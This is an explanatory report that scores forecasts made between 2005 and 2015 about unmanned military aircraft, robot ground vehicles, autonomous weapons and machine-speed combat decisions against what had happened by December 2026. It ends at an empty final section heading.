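# How accurate were forecasts made from 2005 to 2015 about autonomous weapons, automated trading and machine decisions?

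## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Between about 2005 and 2015, military planners, futurists, campaigners, advisers to banks and technologists published forecasts of how soon machines would take over decisions from people. Many were about when military aircraft and vehicles would need no crew, when computers would make combat decisions faster than officers could follow, when weapons would choose their own targets, and how governments would respond. Others were about stock markets, driverless cars, and the judgement of doctors and other professionals. Most of the dates in them have passed, so about thirty of the forecasts can be checked against what had happened by December 2026 to see which ways of reasoning about machines served people well.

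### Why the decade produced so many forecasts

The military forecasters drew most of their evidence from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The US armed forces owned 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and more than 7,500 ten years later, according to the House Intelligence Committee. GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, counted more than 3,000 in February 2006, about 2,000 of them supporting operations in Iraq (*Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2006). Annual spending on the aircraft rose from $284 million in fiscal 2000 to $3.3 billion in fiscal 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012). Scientific American's *The Drone Wars* reports that the Air Force took about twelve years, from 1995 to May 2007, to log its first 250,000 hours of drone flight, eighteen months to log the next 250,000, and a year to log the 250,000 after that.

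People who watched those numbers extrapolated from them. In August 2005 the Pentagon released a roadmap for unmanned aircraft that ran to 2030. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) used it to describe a future in which robotic aircraft, some of them "near-sentient", would carry cargo, make long-range strikes and even fight other aircraft. Gilmore's *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* quoted a Pentagon official, Dyke Weatherington, who pointed to the record in Afghanistan and Iraq and said that the Pentagon's roadmap projected "an increasing level of autonomy". But people on the ground flew most of these drones by remote control, so the growth in their numbers was rather poor evidence that machines would take over decisions from their crews, though it was good evidence that more aircraft would fly with nobody on board.

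In finance, exchanges were moving from trading floors, where people shouted orders, to computers that matched orders automatically, and bankers could see software taking over their staff's work. Optimism about self-driving cars came more specifically from contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where progress was fast enough to make almost any forecast date look reasonable. DARPA first offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set off in March 2004, and the best of them covered about 7 of the 142 miles, as DARPA (2006) told Congress. Nineteen months later, with the prize doubled, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, and a third contest, the Urban Challenge, followed in 2007, according to DARPA (2014).

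### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation means a machine carries out a task by rules people set in advance, as a washing machine does when it runs through its cycle. Autonomy means a machine chooses its own actions, within limits people have set, in situations nobody scripted. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little autonomy because it can find its way round a chair someone has moved.

A separate set of terms describes the person's role. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs approval for each action, as when a banking app holds a payment until the customer taps "approve". A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself but the person watches and can stop it, as a driver does with cruise control. A person is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene in time. A car's airbag, for example, inflates within a few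 hundredths of a second, too fast for the driver to stop it.

A machine's autonomy is separate from the role people have in the loop. An airbag has no autonomy, yet it leaves the driver entirely out of the loop. The rules of the 2005 desert race required vehicles to drive fully autonomously, but people were still on the loop, because a DARPA crew followed each vehicle with a switch that could halt it. Forecasters often treated the two ideas as one, but a forecast about one can come true without any change in the other.

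From here on, *autonomous weapon* means a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its own terms with those of a 2012 Pentagon directive and found that the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon system" also covered weapons under human supervision, for which Human Rights Watch used a separate term. A forecast of autonomous weapons by a certain year could therefore come true under the Pentagon's definition and fail under a stricter one. Human Rights Watch had also argued, in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, that a weapon with a person nominally "on the loop", or supervising it, is effectively "out of the loop" if that supervision is very limited. This would apply, for example, if the operator had only half a second to press a stop button.

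### Which forecasts are in the sample

To enter the sample, a forecast had to come from a named person or body, be made between 2005 and 2015, concern a decision passing from people to machines, and include a date or a measurable claim. The last condition excludes much of the period's writing, which contained predictions of transformation with no amount or date.

Each field also has to include both cautious and bold forecasts. Otherwise, it would be too easy to collect ten excited predictions about robots and show that most of them failed. A prediction that driverless cars would take decades is also a forecast and should be examined just as closely.

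Even with this rule, the sample's main defect is that it over-represents famous forecasts. Forecasts that people still quote ten years later were usually bold or made by someone well known, and people often quote them because they failed so badly. A careful forecast in a consultant's report is usually forgotten, even if it turned out right. The share of correct forecasts among these thirty therefore can't be used to estimate how well the decade's forecasters did in general. The sample can be used to compare the forecasts within it that rested on different kinds of reasoning.

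### The six verdicts

Each forecast receives one of six verdicts. To see how they differ, suppose a transport official forecast in 2008 that half of a city's buses would be driverless by 2015.

| Verdict | Definition | The bus forecast would earn it if… |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The event happened by its date and to the extent stated | half the buses were driverless by the end of 2015 |
| Late | The event happened in full after its date, but by December 2026 | the share reached half in 2022 |
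| Partly right | The direction held, but the extent fell clearly short and still did in December 2026 | a tenth of the buses were driverless |
| Wrong | The event had not happened by December 2026, and nothing substantial had moved towards it, or the opposite happened | every bus still had a driver |
| Not yet due | The date lies after December 2026 and the event has not happened | the official had named 2035 |
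| Too vague to score | The wording fixes no event that two readers could check and agree on | the official had said only that buses would "become intelligent" |

If a forecast makes a measurable claim but gives no date, we use December 2026. We also note whether each late or wrong forecast was too fast or too slow. Late forecasts are too fast by definition, but wrong ones can err in either direction. For example, an official who said that no driverless bus would run before 2020, in a city where some ran in 2016, was too slow. If a group's errors all run in the same direction, the group has a bias that can be corrected for. It also helps to know each forecast's *horizon*, the time between when it was made and the date it names.

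It takes judgement to decide whether a forecast is "partly right" or "wrong", and when its wording is too vague. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that when eight experts rated a hundred technology forecasts from a 1967 book, they agreed least about the ambiguously worded ones.

### A worked example: the one-third law of 2000

In 2000, Congress set one of the best-known dates in military robotics. It is too early for the 2005 to 2015 sample, but it is a useful example because it shows nearly every problem that can arise in scoring a forecast.

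Section 220 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, set the armed forces a goal of fielding unmanned, remotely controlled technology so that one third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" would be unmanned by 2010 and one third of "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. The section defined both categories narrowly. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft that the Air Force planned to have in fiscal 2010, plus at least thirty unmanned combat aircraft able to get through working air defences. Thirty unmanned aircraft would therefore meet the target if the fleet had no more than sixty crewed ones. The ground vehicles were only those that the Army would buy through one programme, the Future Combat System.

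An aircraft or vehicle qualified if it was "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled" and the services could deploy it, recover it and use it again. The armed forces could therefore have met both goals using only remotely controlled ones, without letting machines make any decisions.

They met neither goal. For the air goal, the Pentagon merged its Air Force and Navy projects into a joint unmanned combat aircraft programme in October 2003. Congress, which had set the goal, cut the Air Force's money for the programme by almost half in fiscal 2005, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense ended it in 2006. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* records that no joint successor had begun by May 2007 and that none seemed likely. The F-117 retired on April 22, 2008, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Remembering the F-117 Nighthawk*. That left about twenty B-2s in the crewed strike fleet.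 Ten unmanned aircraft would then have made up a third of the whole strike fleet, but in 2010 it had none.

The ground goal cannot be scored literally, because the fleet of which one third was to be unmanned never existed. It was to come from the Future Combat System programme, an attempt to build an entire brigade from scratch around a wireless network, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, according to RAND's study of the programme's lessons. If the goal is read more generously, as one third of the Army's combat vehicles, it failed by a wide margin. The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. A decade after the deadline, the Army was reportedly about to halt its main robotic combat vehicle, according to the Congressional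 Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). If the two goals had been forecasts, both would have been wrong because they expected change too soon, though the second only on the generous reading.

Counting all military aircraft gives almost the opposite result. Unmanned aircraft rose from 5% of all US military aircraft in 2005 to 41% by early 2012, according to Aviation Week's *CRS: UAVs Make Up 41% of DOD Aircraft*. Someone who remembered the law as "a third of military aircraft" could call it a success, perhaps a year or two late. But Lawfare, a site on law and security, relayed counts from the same period of 7,494 drones and 10,767 crewed aircraft, and only 161 of the drones were Predators and Reapers, the large types best known for drone strikes. Crewed aircraft still received 92% of the money for buying aircraft. CSIS's *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2021*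 reports that in the Air Force alone, the unmanned share had levelled off at 6% by the 2021 budget. The unmanned share is therefore 41%, 6% or zero, depending on which aircraft one counts.

Later writers made scoring harder by misstating the law. When DARPA explained its desert races to Congress in 2006, it misquoted "a goal" as "the goal" and called it a mandate. *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a comment on Military.com, gave the goal as a third of all military vehicles, in the air and on the ground, by 2015. Two decades later, FedScoop described it as 30 percent of all Army vehicles. None of these errors is extreme, but each changes what would count as success, so anyone who scores a retelling is grading a different goal from the one in the law.

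### Targets are not forecasts

A more basic reason not to score the law as a failed prediction is that it set targets. A *target* is a goal that a body sets for itself, while a forecast states what someone expects to happen. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and proposed the goals, was open about their being targets. In an interview for Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he conceded that the dates "are a challenge" and compared himself to a man firing a shotgun into the heavens to get somebody's attention. Six years later, *Senators Love Robots* stated, "Nobody expected it to happen, literally." By then the committee was trying a different approach, and its version of the 2007 defence budget would have required the Pentagon to certify, before developing any new crewed system, that an unmanned one could not do the job.

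The article from 2000 quotes real forecasts by other people. Paul Hoeper, the Army official in charge of buying weapons, said that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, but that learning to win battles with them would be difficult. His forecast is too vague to score because it depends on what "developing" means. Five vehicles drove themselves across a desert in 2005, but the Army still had no robotic fighting vehicle ready for service in 2015. Philip Condit, who ran Boeing, expected the technology to come fairly quickly. He thought the obstacle would be finding the money to produce it in quantity while large bills for new crewed fighters were also due. Condit gave no date, but his forecast fairly describes what happened to the joint aircraft programme and was a better guide than the law.

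Official documents often mix forecasts with plans. *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* accurately called the Pentagon's roadmap both a "forecast and plan". Each statement in such a document therefore has to be classified by its wording. A statement that a capability will probably arrive by a certain year is a forecast, while a statement that a service intends to have it is a target. Missing a target is evidence about budgets and resolve as much as about foresight.

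A target can also change events even if nobody meets it. The Army missed Warner's ground-vehicle goal, but DARPA used that goal to justify its races, which set off much of the later work on driverless cars.

### Warnings and conditional forecasts

Warnings can also prevent what they predict, and they are more awkward to score because the people who issue them hope to be wrong. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them, as Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity report* summarises. If governments had promptly agreed to a ban and kept to it, the weapons would never have appeared, and a naive scorer would have counted the warning as a false alarm. The best-known example is the "millennium bug". Programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and January 1, 2000 passed quietly. People have argued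 ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

Most warnings are *conditional forecasts*, which apply only if some condition is met, such as a change of policy. In a warning, the condition is usually that nobody acts, and the author often leaves it unsaid. Scoring one means writing out the condition and checking whether it was met before looking at the outcome. If it was met, the forecast is scored like any other; otherwise it is left out of the count, because we can only guess what would have happened if the condition had been met.

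Bad forecasters could abuse that rule, because they can always claim that people acted on their warnings. The claim therefore needs evidence of a law, a rule, a budget or a documented change of practice that was in place before the forecast date and plausibly large enough to affect the outcome. A conference or a worried editorial is not enough. If nobody did what the author urged and the predicted event still did not happen on time, the forecast counts as "late" or "wrong", however good the author's reasons for the warning.

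## The Pentagon's 2005 timetable for replacing crewed aircraft, and the Army's robot vehicles

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) included a timetable for unmanned aircraft to enter one kind of mission after another, from radio relay to cargo flights. It also sets out the reasoning behind the timetable, so we can check the argument as well as the dates.

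The mission dates are mostly forecasts rather than targets. Dyke Weatherington, the deputy head of the task force behind the roadmap, told reporters that it was "not a budget document" and did not direct anybody to do anything, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the planners linked several missions to existing programmes, so some dates also reflect what the services were already trying to build.

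### The mission timetable

Most of the timetable depended on two programmes. Global Hawk is a large jet that can circle at about 60,000 feet for more than a day while its sensors scan the ground. J-UCAS (Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems), which the Pentagon ended in 2006, was developing stealthy jets to attack air defences and other well-protected targets.

The planners wrote only that unmanned aircraft "may eventually supplement" crewed ones in these roles, so a forecast in the table counts as correct if US forces were regularly using an unmanned aircraft for the mission by the end of the five-year window, even if crewed aircraft kept doing it too. Drones that fly one way and explode do not count, because the roadmap's definition covers only aircraft that come back.

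| Mission and last year of its window | Crewed aircraft doing it in 2005 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio relay, 2010 | Several special-purpose types | Global Hawks with relay equipment were working over Afghanistan by 2011 | Late |
| Suppressing enemy radars and missiles, 2010 | EA-6B | J-UCAS ended in 2006, and the Navy replaced the EA-6B with the EA-18G, which has a crew of two | Wrong |
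| Signals intelligence, 2015 | Rivet Joint, ARIES II | The Air Force declared a Global Hawk version built to carry signals sensors ready for operations in 2011 | Correct |
| Maritime patrol, 2015 | P-3 | The Navy first deployed the Triton, its version of Global Hawk, in 2020 and declared it ready for operations in 2023 | Late |
| Penetrating strike, 2015 | F-117 | The X-47B test aircraft landed on a carrier in 2013, but the Navy never armed it or put it into service | Wrong |
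| Aerial refuelling, 2020 | KC-135, KC-10, KC-130 | A prototype of the MQ-25 tanker refuelled a Navy fighter in 2021, but the type had not entered service | Partly right |
| Surveillance and battle management, 2025 | E-3, E-8 | Global Hawks did some of the radar surveillance, but people in crewed aircraft still directed the battle | Partly right |
| Air-to-air combat, 2025 | F-14, F-15, F-16 | Prototypes of unmanned wingman aircraft were flying, but crewed fighters still did the job | Partly right |
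| Airlift, 2030 | C-5, C-17, C-130 | All three types still flew with crews | Not yet due |

The roadmap also listed two combined missions for strike aircraft, one for 2020 and one for 2030. These combine roles that already have their own rows, so scoring them too would count the same errors twice.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A generous scorer could call the maritime patrol forecast correct because the Navy began flying a few modified Global Hawks over the sea near the Persian Gulf in 2009, in a demonstration that lasted for years. But the planners had in mind a particular programme, which became the Triton. Even the Triton took over only part of the P-3's work, since the Navy bought another crewed aircraft, the P-8, to hunt submarines.

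"Partly right" is generous for air combat, where unmanned aircraft had got no further than prototypes. It fits battle management only if surveillance is judged separately from directing other aircraft. The E-3 watches the sky and the E-8 watched vehicles on the ground, but both also carried controllers who told other aircraft where to go. A later Global Hawk had a radar that could track vehicles, so part of the surveillance did move to an unmanned aircraft. The Air Force chose the crewed E-7 in 2022 to follow the E-3, and retired the E-8 in 2023 without a direct successor. The Pentagon tried to cancel the E-7 in 2025, but it wanted satellites and more of the Navy's crewed E-2Ds instead.

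### Why sensors did better than weapons

The planners sorted the missions into two families, "payload with persistence" and weapon delivery. In the first, aircraft carry something useful and stay up for a long time, as relays, tankers and patrol aircraft do. They thought progress in weapon delivery would depend on greater autonomy, because those missions involve a "large number of decisions in a short span".

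The one correct forecast and both late ones belong to the first family, and both wrong ones belong to the second. Autonomy may therefore have been the bottleneck, as the planners had warned.

I think this is only half right, because money and preference also did much to hold these aircraft back. The Pentagon ended J-UCAS before its two full-sized designs, the X-45C and X-47B, had flown. The Navy kept the X-47B as an experiment. It landed itself on a moving aircraft carrier in July 2013, one of the hardest things naval pilots do, and took on fuel in mid-air in April 2015. The Navy had planned to follow it with an unmanned aircraft for surveillance and strike, but in 2016 it asked for a tanker instead. This became the MQ-25, whose main job is to help crewed fighters fly further.

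Although the planners expected too much of aircraft that make their own decisions, they underestimated the demand for aircraft that people fly remotely. Their roadmap listed 60 planned MQ-9s, the larger successor to the Predator that the Air Force later named the Reaper, and the Air Force went on to buy more than 300. Crews on the ground fly the Reaper by satellite link, and it has mostly worked where the enemy could not shoot it down. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's earlier *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) counted 90 unmanned aircraft in the field and forecast 290 by 2010. GAO's count for early 2006 was more than ten times that forecast, although it included many small hand-launched models that the earlier figures probably left out.

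### The argument from processor speed

Why did the planners think a machine might replace a fighter pilot by the 2020s? Their answer was mostly about computer chips.

They began by estimating the brain's computing capacity. Human capabilities, they wrote, are "generally agreed" to equal 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) and 100 million megabytes of memory, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second and 10¹⁴ bytes. The numbers match those Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published in 1998. He estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is roughly that many times larger.

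This is a reasonable way to get a rough number, but it assumes that the rest of the brain works much as the retina does, and there was no general agreement about the result. In *The Singularity Is Near*, published the same year as the roadmap, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a figure a hundred times higher, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a hundredfold difference moves the date by about ten years.

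The next step was to extrapolate using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. The planners wrote that supercomputers were within a factor of ten of the brain and could match it by about 2015. Elsewhere in the roadmap they gave the same year for microprocessors, the single chips inside ordinary computers. Both cannot be right:

- A tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings. At 18 months each, supercomputers would have reached the brain's supposed speed in about 2010.
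- A good desktop chip of the time, the Pentium 4, ran at very roughly 10,000 MIPS, which is 10,000 times too slow. Closing that gap takes about thirteen doublings, or twenty years, which gives 2025.

The supercomputer forecast came true about ten years earlier than predicted. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 100 trillion calculations per second in 2005, the year the roadmap came out. These were arithmetic operations, which are not quite the same as instructions but are the nearest thing that people routinely measure.

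The planners also expected a processor of this speed to cost about $10,000 by 2030. The price did fall that far, but again sooner than they forecast. In 2017, nine of Nvidia's best gaming cards, costing around $6,300 in total, could together do about 100 trillion calculations per second. By early 2025, a single card costing about $2,000 could do the same.

The planners predicted the price correctly but misjudged where the speed would come from. They expected existing manufacturing methods to stop at features of about 0.1 micron and silicon to reach its limits between 2015 and 2020, after which computers might use light, molecules or DNA. But Intel was already selling chips made with a 0.09-micron process in 2004, and graphics cards still used silicon chips in 2025.

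The planners concluded that once the hardware was good enough, the robot's version of Top Gun, the Navy's school for fighter pilots, would be "a post-flight download in seconds". They were right that software is quick to copy. Each human pilot takes years to train, while a program that can fly a fighter can be copied to a thousand aircraft within hours. But somebody has to develop that program first, and the planners didn't forecast when that would happen.

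The planners knew about this gap. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that a machine would have to match the brain in speed, memory and "quality of algorithms", but that nobody knew how much software amounted to thinking. It added that software was generally worse than people at recognising patterns. Yet the planners drew trend lines for only two of the three requirements. They may have been influenced by the Air Force's failed attempt in the 1980s to build a robotic assistant for fighter pilots, which the roadmap attributed to slow processors.

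The faster chips did help people find better algorithms. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported a neural network, trained on graphics cards, that made fewer errors than a person at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. In 2005, hardware trends alone would have given a better estimate of when computers would recognize images than most people had. They were still a poor way to predict when fighter pilots would be replaced, because an unmanned fighter also needs sensors, radio links that an enemy cannot jam, years of testing and a government willing to pay for it. Nor would faster chips remove an obstacle that Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out at the time, which was that officials were reluctant to let a machine decide when to release weapons.

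### A ladder of autonomy

The roadmap also has a chart that plots aircraft on ten levels of autonomy over time, up to 2025. At level 1 a person guides the aircraft remotely, and at level 4 it can replan its own route. Levels 5 and above describe groups of aircraft, ending with "fully autonomous swarms" at level 10. The planners placed the Predator at about level 2 and Global Hawk almost at level 3. J-UCAS was supposed to demonstrate at least level 6, where a group of aircraft can change its tactics during a mission.

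The Office of the Secretary of Defense's 2001 roadmap recorded that the Air Force intended to demonstrate level 6 on this scale by 2007 and level 8 by 2013, and that the Navy wanted level 7 by 2008. These are targets, so they are not included in the count of forecasts. There was some early progress. In February 2005, two X-45As, the small test aircraft of J-UCAS, jointly determined which was better placed to attack a simulated target, and a person on the ground then approved the attack. J-UCAS, which was supposed to take this work further, ended a year later.

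The chart is too vague to score as a forecast. Its upper levels measure how well aircraft cooperate more than how well any of them makes decisions. An aircraft that could win a dogfight on its own would rank below two survey drones that agree on how to divide up a field. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small drones from fighter jets, and they flew in formation without anybody steering them individually. One reader might put that at level 5 and another at level 10. The levels also leave out whether a person has to approve an attack, so a swarm at the top level could still need that approval.

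### What removing the pilot saved

A month after the roadmap came out, Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, was much more cautious at a seminar on Capitol Hill. He said the Air Force's analysis was that an aircraft big enough to hold a person might as well carry one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he said "it's a wash" for the near term, because taking out the pilot saves the weight and cost of the ejection seat and displays, but the Air Force then has to pay for secure communications to control the aircraft and its weapons.

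The Pentagon's own arithmetic supports him. In 2001 the Office of the Secretary of Defense had compared the price of ordinary F-16 fighters with that of imaginary F-16s without pilots. An F-16 cost $30 million. The equipment for a pilot weighed about 3,000 pounds, and at roughly $1,500 a pound, removing it would bring the price down to about $25 million. But the pilotless version would also need a ground control station, which the planners priced at another $25 million. For *n* aircraft, then, the comparison is:

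- with pilots: 30*n* million dollars
- without pilots: 25*n* + 25 million dollars

Removing the pilot costs an extra $20 million with one aircraft, breaks even with five, and saves only $5 million with six, provided that one station can control all six at once.

The same planners thought a new design could do far better. They assumed a small combat drone would cost $10 million and its ground station $20 million. At those prices, buying one drone would break even and buying six would save $100 million. But most of that saving comes from building a smaller aircraft. The design they had in mind weighed 7,500 pounds, compared with 19,000 for the F-16. By 2005 the two J-UCAS designs had grown to gross weights of 36,500 and 46,000 pounds, about as much as a fully loaded F-16 or more, so Hoffman's rule applies to them.

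A better argument for the drone concerned training. An F-16 spends about 95% of its flying hours on training, so an aircraft built to last 8,000 hours gives only 400 hours of combat. The planners imagined keeping drones in storage boxes while their operators practised on simulators, so that a drone built for 5,000 hours could spend 2,500 of them in combat. With about six times the combat hours at half the price, the drone's purchase cost per combat hour would be about a twelfth of the F-16's. I find this quite persuasive on paper. However, the planners warned that crewed squadrons would need real drones to train with and that the services would still have to keep enough mechanics for a war. J-UCAS never entered service, so nobody found out how much of the saving was achievable.

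Global Hawk is the best test of Hoffman's view. It did much the same job as the U-2, a crewed spy plane that first flew in 1955. In 2012 the Air Force proposed retiring the version of Global Hawk that was meant to replace the U-2, because keeping the old aircraft would be cheaper. Congress refused, and Global Hawk later became cheaper to fly. Hoffman's claim covered only large aircraft in the near term, and it was correct within those limits.

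General John Jumper, who was then retiring as head of the Air Force, thought long-range strike would suit unmanned aircraft, but he did not want to use them for air-to-air combat until they had shown they could match well-trained pilots. He gave no date, so his forecast is too vague to score. His advice about fighters was sensible, but long-range strike turned out to be no easier to hand over to unmanned aircraft.

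### Robot soldiers by 2015 or 2025

The forecasts for ground robots were bolder and less accurate. Project Alpha, a small group at the US Joint Forces Command that looked for new military ideas, had described a "largely robotic" fighting force in 2025. Kurzweil repeated this in *The Singularity Is Near* as a sign of where warfare was heading. The group imagined machines ranging from tiny robots to large aircraft, as well as vehicles that could walk over rough ground. People would set how much autonomy each machine had.

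The forecast was wrong because it expected change too soon. In 2025 the US armed forces still had about 1.3 million people on active duty, and the Army had no robotic fighting vehicle in regular service. The services owned thousands of small drones, but people still drove nearly all the vehicles, held the ground and fired most of the weapons, so the force was not largely robotic in any ordinary sense.

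In February 2005 the New York Times reported a Pentagon prediction that robots would be a major fighting force in the US military in less than a decade, hunting and killing enemies. The prediction was wrong about robot soldiers, the subject of the article. It looks much more accurate if "robots" includes aircraft, because Predators and Reapers had killed thousands of people by 2015, though crews flew them from the ground. The article also reported that some of those involved thought fully developed robot soldiers could take at least thirty more years, a forecast that can't be judged until 2035.

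The ground robots that the Army and the other services had in 2005 mostly dealt with bombs, according to the roadmap's appendix on ground vehicles. The services had bought 271 of one bomb-disposal robot, which weighed 600 pounds and ran for two hours. In fiscal 2004, they had sent more than 200 new robots of various kinds to the Middle East and Afghanistan. An operator drove most of the machines by radio or cable, usually from less than a mile or two away.

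Unmanned vehicles had already fired anti-tank rockets, Javelin and Hellfire missiles, and more than 500 machine-gun rounds in Army experiments between 2002 and 2004, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In the last test, a robot fired a grenade launcher while a person drove it remotely. The Army sent three small robots with machine guns to Iraq in 2007, but commanders were wary of them, and the robots apparently never fired at anyone. The Marines planned to equip a first unit with an armed robot called Gladiator in 2009 but never fielded it.

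The Army's more ambitious plans for robot vehicles depended on Future Combat Systems, a programme to build new brigades. Congress had tied its one-third goal for ground vehicles to this programme. In 2005 it covered 18 kinds of equipment, which were due to reach an experimental brigade in 2008 and enter service in 2014. They included a small robot for searching buildings, a 2.5-ton vehicle that could carry supplies or clear mines, and armed robots that would scout ahead of the troops.

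Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the programme's crewed vehicles in April 2009, and the rest of the programme soon collapsed. The Army had made these vehicles light because it expected its network to reveal the enemy before the enemy could strike. Gates's main complaint, which had little to do with robots, was that this design did not reflect what roadside bombs had done to vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army kept developing some of the robots, but by the end of 2011 it had dropped the supply vehicle and its armed version. Only the small robot that a soldier could carry reached troops in any number.

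The programme ended for other reasons, so its cancellation doesn't clearly show that robots were too difficult to build. It does show the danger of basing a forecast on a single large programme, because the robots were cancelled along with it, much as had happened in the air with J-UCAS. Ground robots also had a technical problem. An aircraft at 20,000 feet has very little to hit, while a ground vehicle has to deal with ditches, mud, rubble and wire, and hills and buildings block its radio signal.

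### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ground robots eventually became important in the war in Ukraine, rather than in the American war that people had imagined. By 2024, small flying drones monitored the front line so closely that carrying food or ammunition to a trench had become one of the most dangerous jobs there. Ukrainian units began to send small tracked and wheeled robots instead, and also used them to bring back the wounded and lay mines.

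Some of the robots also fight. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only ground robots and flying drones. In July 2025 another unit reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no Ukrainian infantry present. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply 15,000 ground robots that year, and in April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Armies announce successes more readily than failures, so these accounts probably overstate the robots' reliability, but an army that uses them this often must find them useful.

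This does not change the verdicts on the American forecasts, which were about the US armed forces. If the New York Times prediction had been about any army in the world, it would be fair to call it partly right, since the machines did arrive, though about ten years late and mostly to carry supplies.

Ukraine also took a quite different approach from Future Combat Systems. Its robots are cheap and fairly crude, and units expect to lose them. The 2005 roadmap had recommended something similar for aircraft. It described a "50 percent solution tomorrow" as often better than a 95 percent solution in ten years, and suggested treating drones like toasters or video recorders, which people replace when a better model comes out.

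Most of the robots in Ukraine have little autonomy. A soldier in a shelter usually drives them by video, often while a second person flies a drone overhead to show the way. Some robots can follow a route or keep going for a while when jamming cuts the radio link.

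## The Air Force's 2009 forecast of combat decisions at machine speed

The 2005 timetable mainly forecast which aircraft would fly without a crew. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) also forecast who, or what, would make decisions in combat. Its boldest claim was that by 2047, the service's hundredth anniversary, technology would be able to make a combat decision from start to finish in millionths or billionths of a second.

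The planners were describing the "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle, or OODA loop, which the American fighter pilot and military theorist John Boyd developed in the 1970s. A pilot observes a dot on the radar, orients by working out what it probably is and what it might do next, decides whether to attack, and acts by turning or firing. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. Boyd argued that the side that completes the cycle faster has a large advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists.

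The planners expected computers to compress this loop into a "perceive and act" vector, with people increasingly moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for certain decisions. They also expected advances in artificial intelligence to let machines make combat decisions within legal and policy limits, without necessarily needing human input.

### How fast a combat decision can be

This forecast is not yet due, but taken literally, it is close to impossible. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second) and 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth). A radar pulse therefore takes 200 microseconds to reach an aircraft 30 kilometres away and return, before a computer can start processing the echo. A missile flying at 1,200 metres per second moves about a millimetre in a microsecond. Faster chips can reduce the time needed to orient and decide, but the time needed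 to observe and act depends on distances and moving parts.

Electronic warfare is an exception. In 2009, radar jammers could already respond to an incoming pulse in about a microsecond, because both the observing and the acting are done with radio signals. But these jammers follow rules that engineers set in advance, so they are automated rather than autonomous.

The planners compared the fast machine to a chess master who beats proficient players. The comparison is odd because the master wins mostly by understanding the position better. Boyd also considered orienting most important, and the phrase "perceive and act" leaves it out. In many wars it is hard to tell whether a truck is carrying fighters or a family, and a quick answer helps little if it is wrong.

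The planners also wrote that people would monitor operations and keep the ability to override the system "instantaneously". But a person needs roughly a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to react to something simple. A supervisor could set limits beforehand or stop the next attack, but could not react in time to stop the current one.

### The condition on lethal decisions

The U.S. Air Force planners wrote that letting a machine make lethal decisions was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". This was the main condition of their 2047 forecast, and people who quote the forecast often leave it out. The questions included whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits to set. The planners wanted leaders to settle these questions soon, so that the technology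 did not develop without guidance. Even after leaders had settled them, commanders would choose how much autonomy to allow for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission.

The forecast's claim about speed is therefore unconditional, but its claim that machines would use that speed to kill depended on leaders resolving those questions. They had not done so by December 2026, although US policy had set out a way to approve such weapons since 2012. This report leaves the second claim out of its count.

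The Air Force replaced the whole 2009 document in February 2014. That document had expected machines to act, but the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) predicted that within 25 years autonomy would speed up the loop "to provide critical information to decision makers" far faster than people could. It still said that machines might one day select and attack targets independently, but that the Pentagon must first address the legal, moral and ethical concerns.

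Their new example of machine speed was also much better. Some modern fighter jets are so unstable that no pilot could correct them quickly enough, so a computer makes constant small adjustments while the pilot decides where to go. People had handed this kind of fast correction to computers decades earlier, and hardly anyone objected, because the computers were not choosing whom to kill.

### The claims with nearer dates

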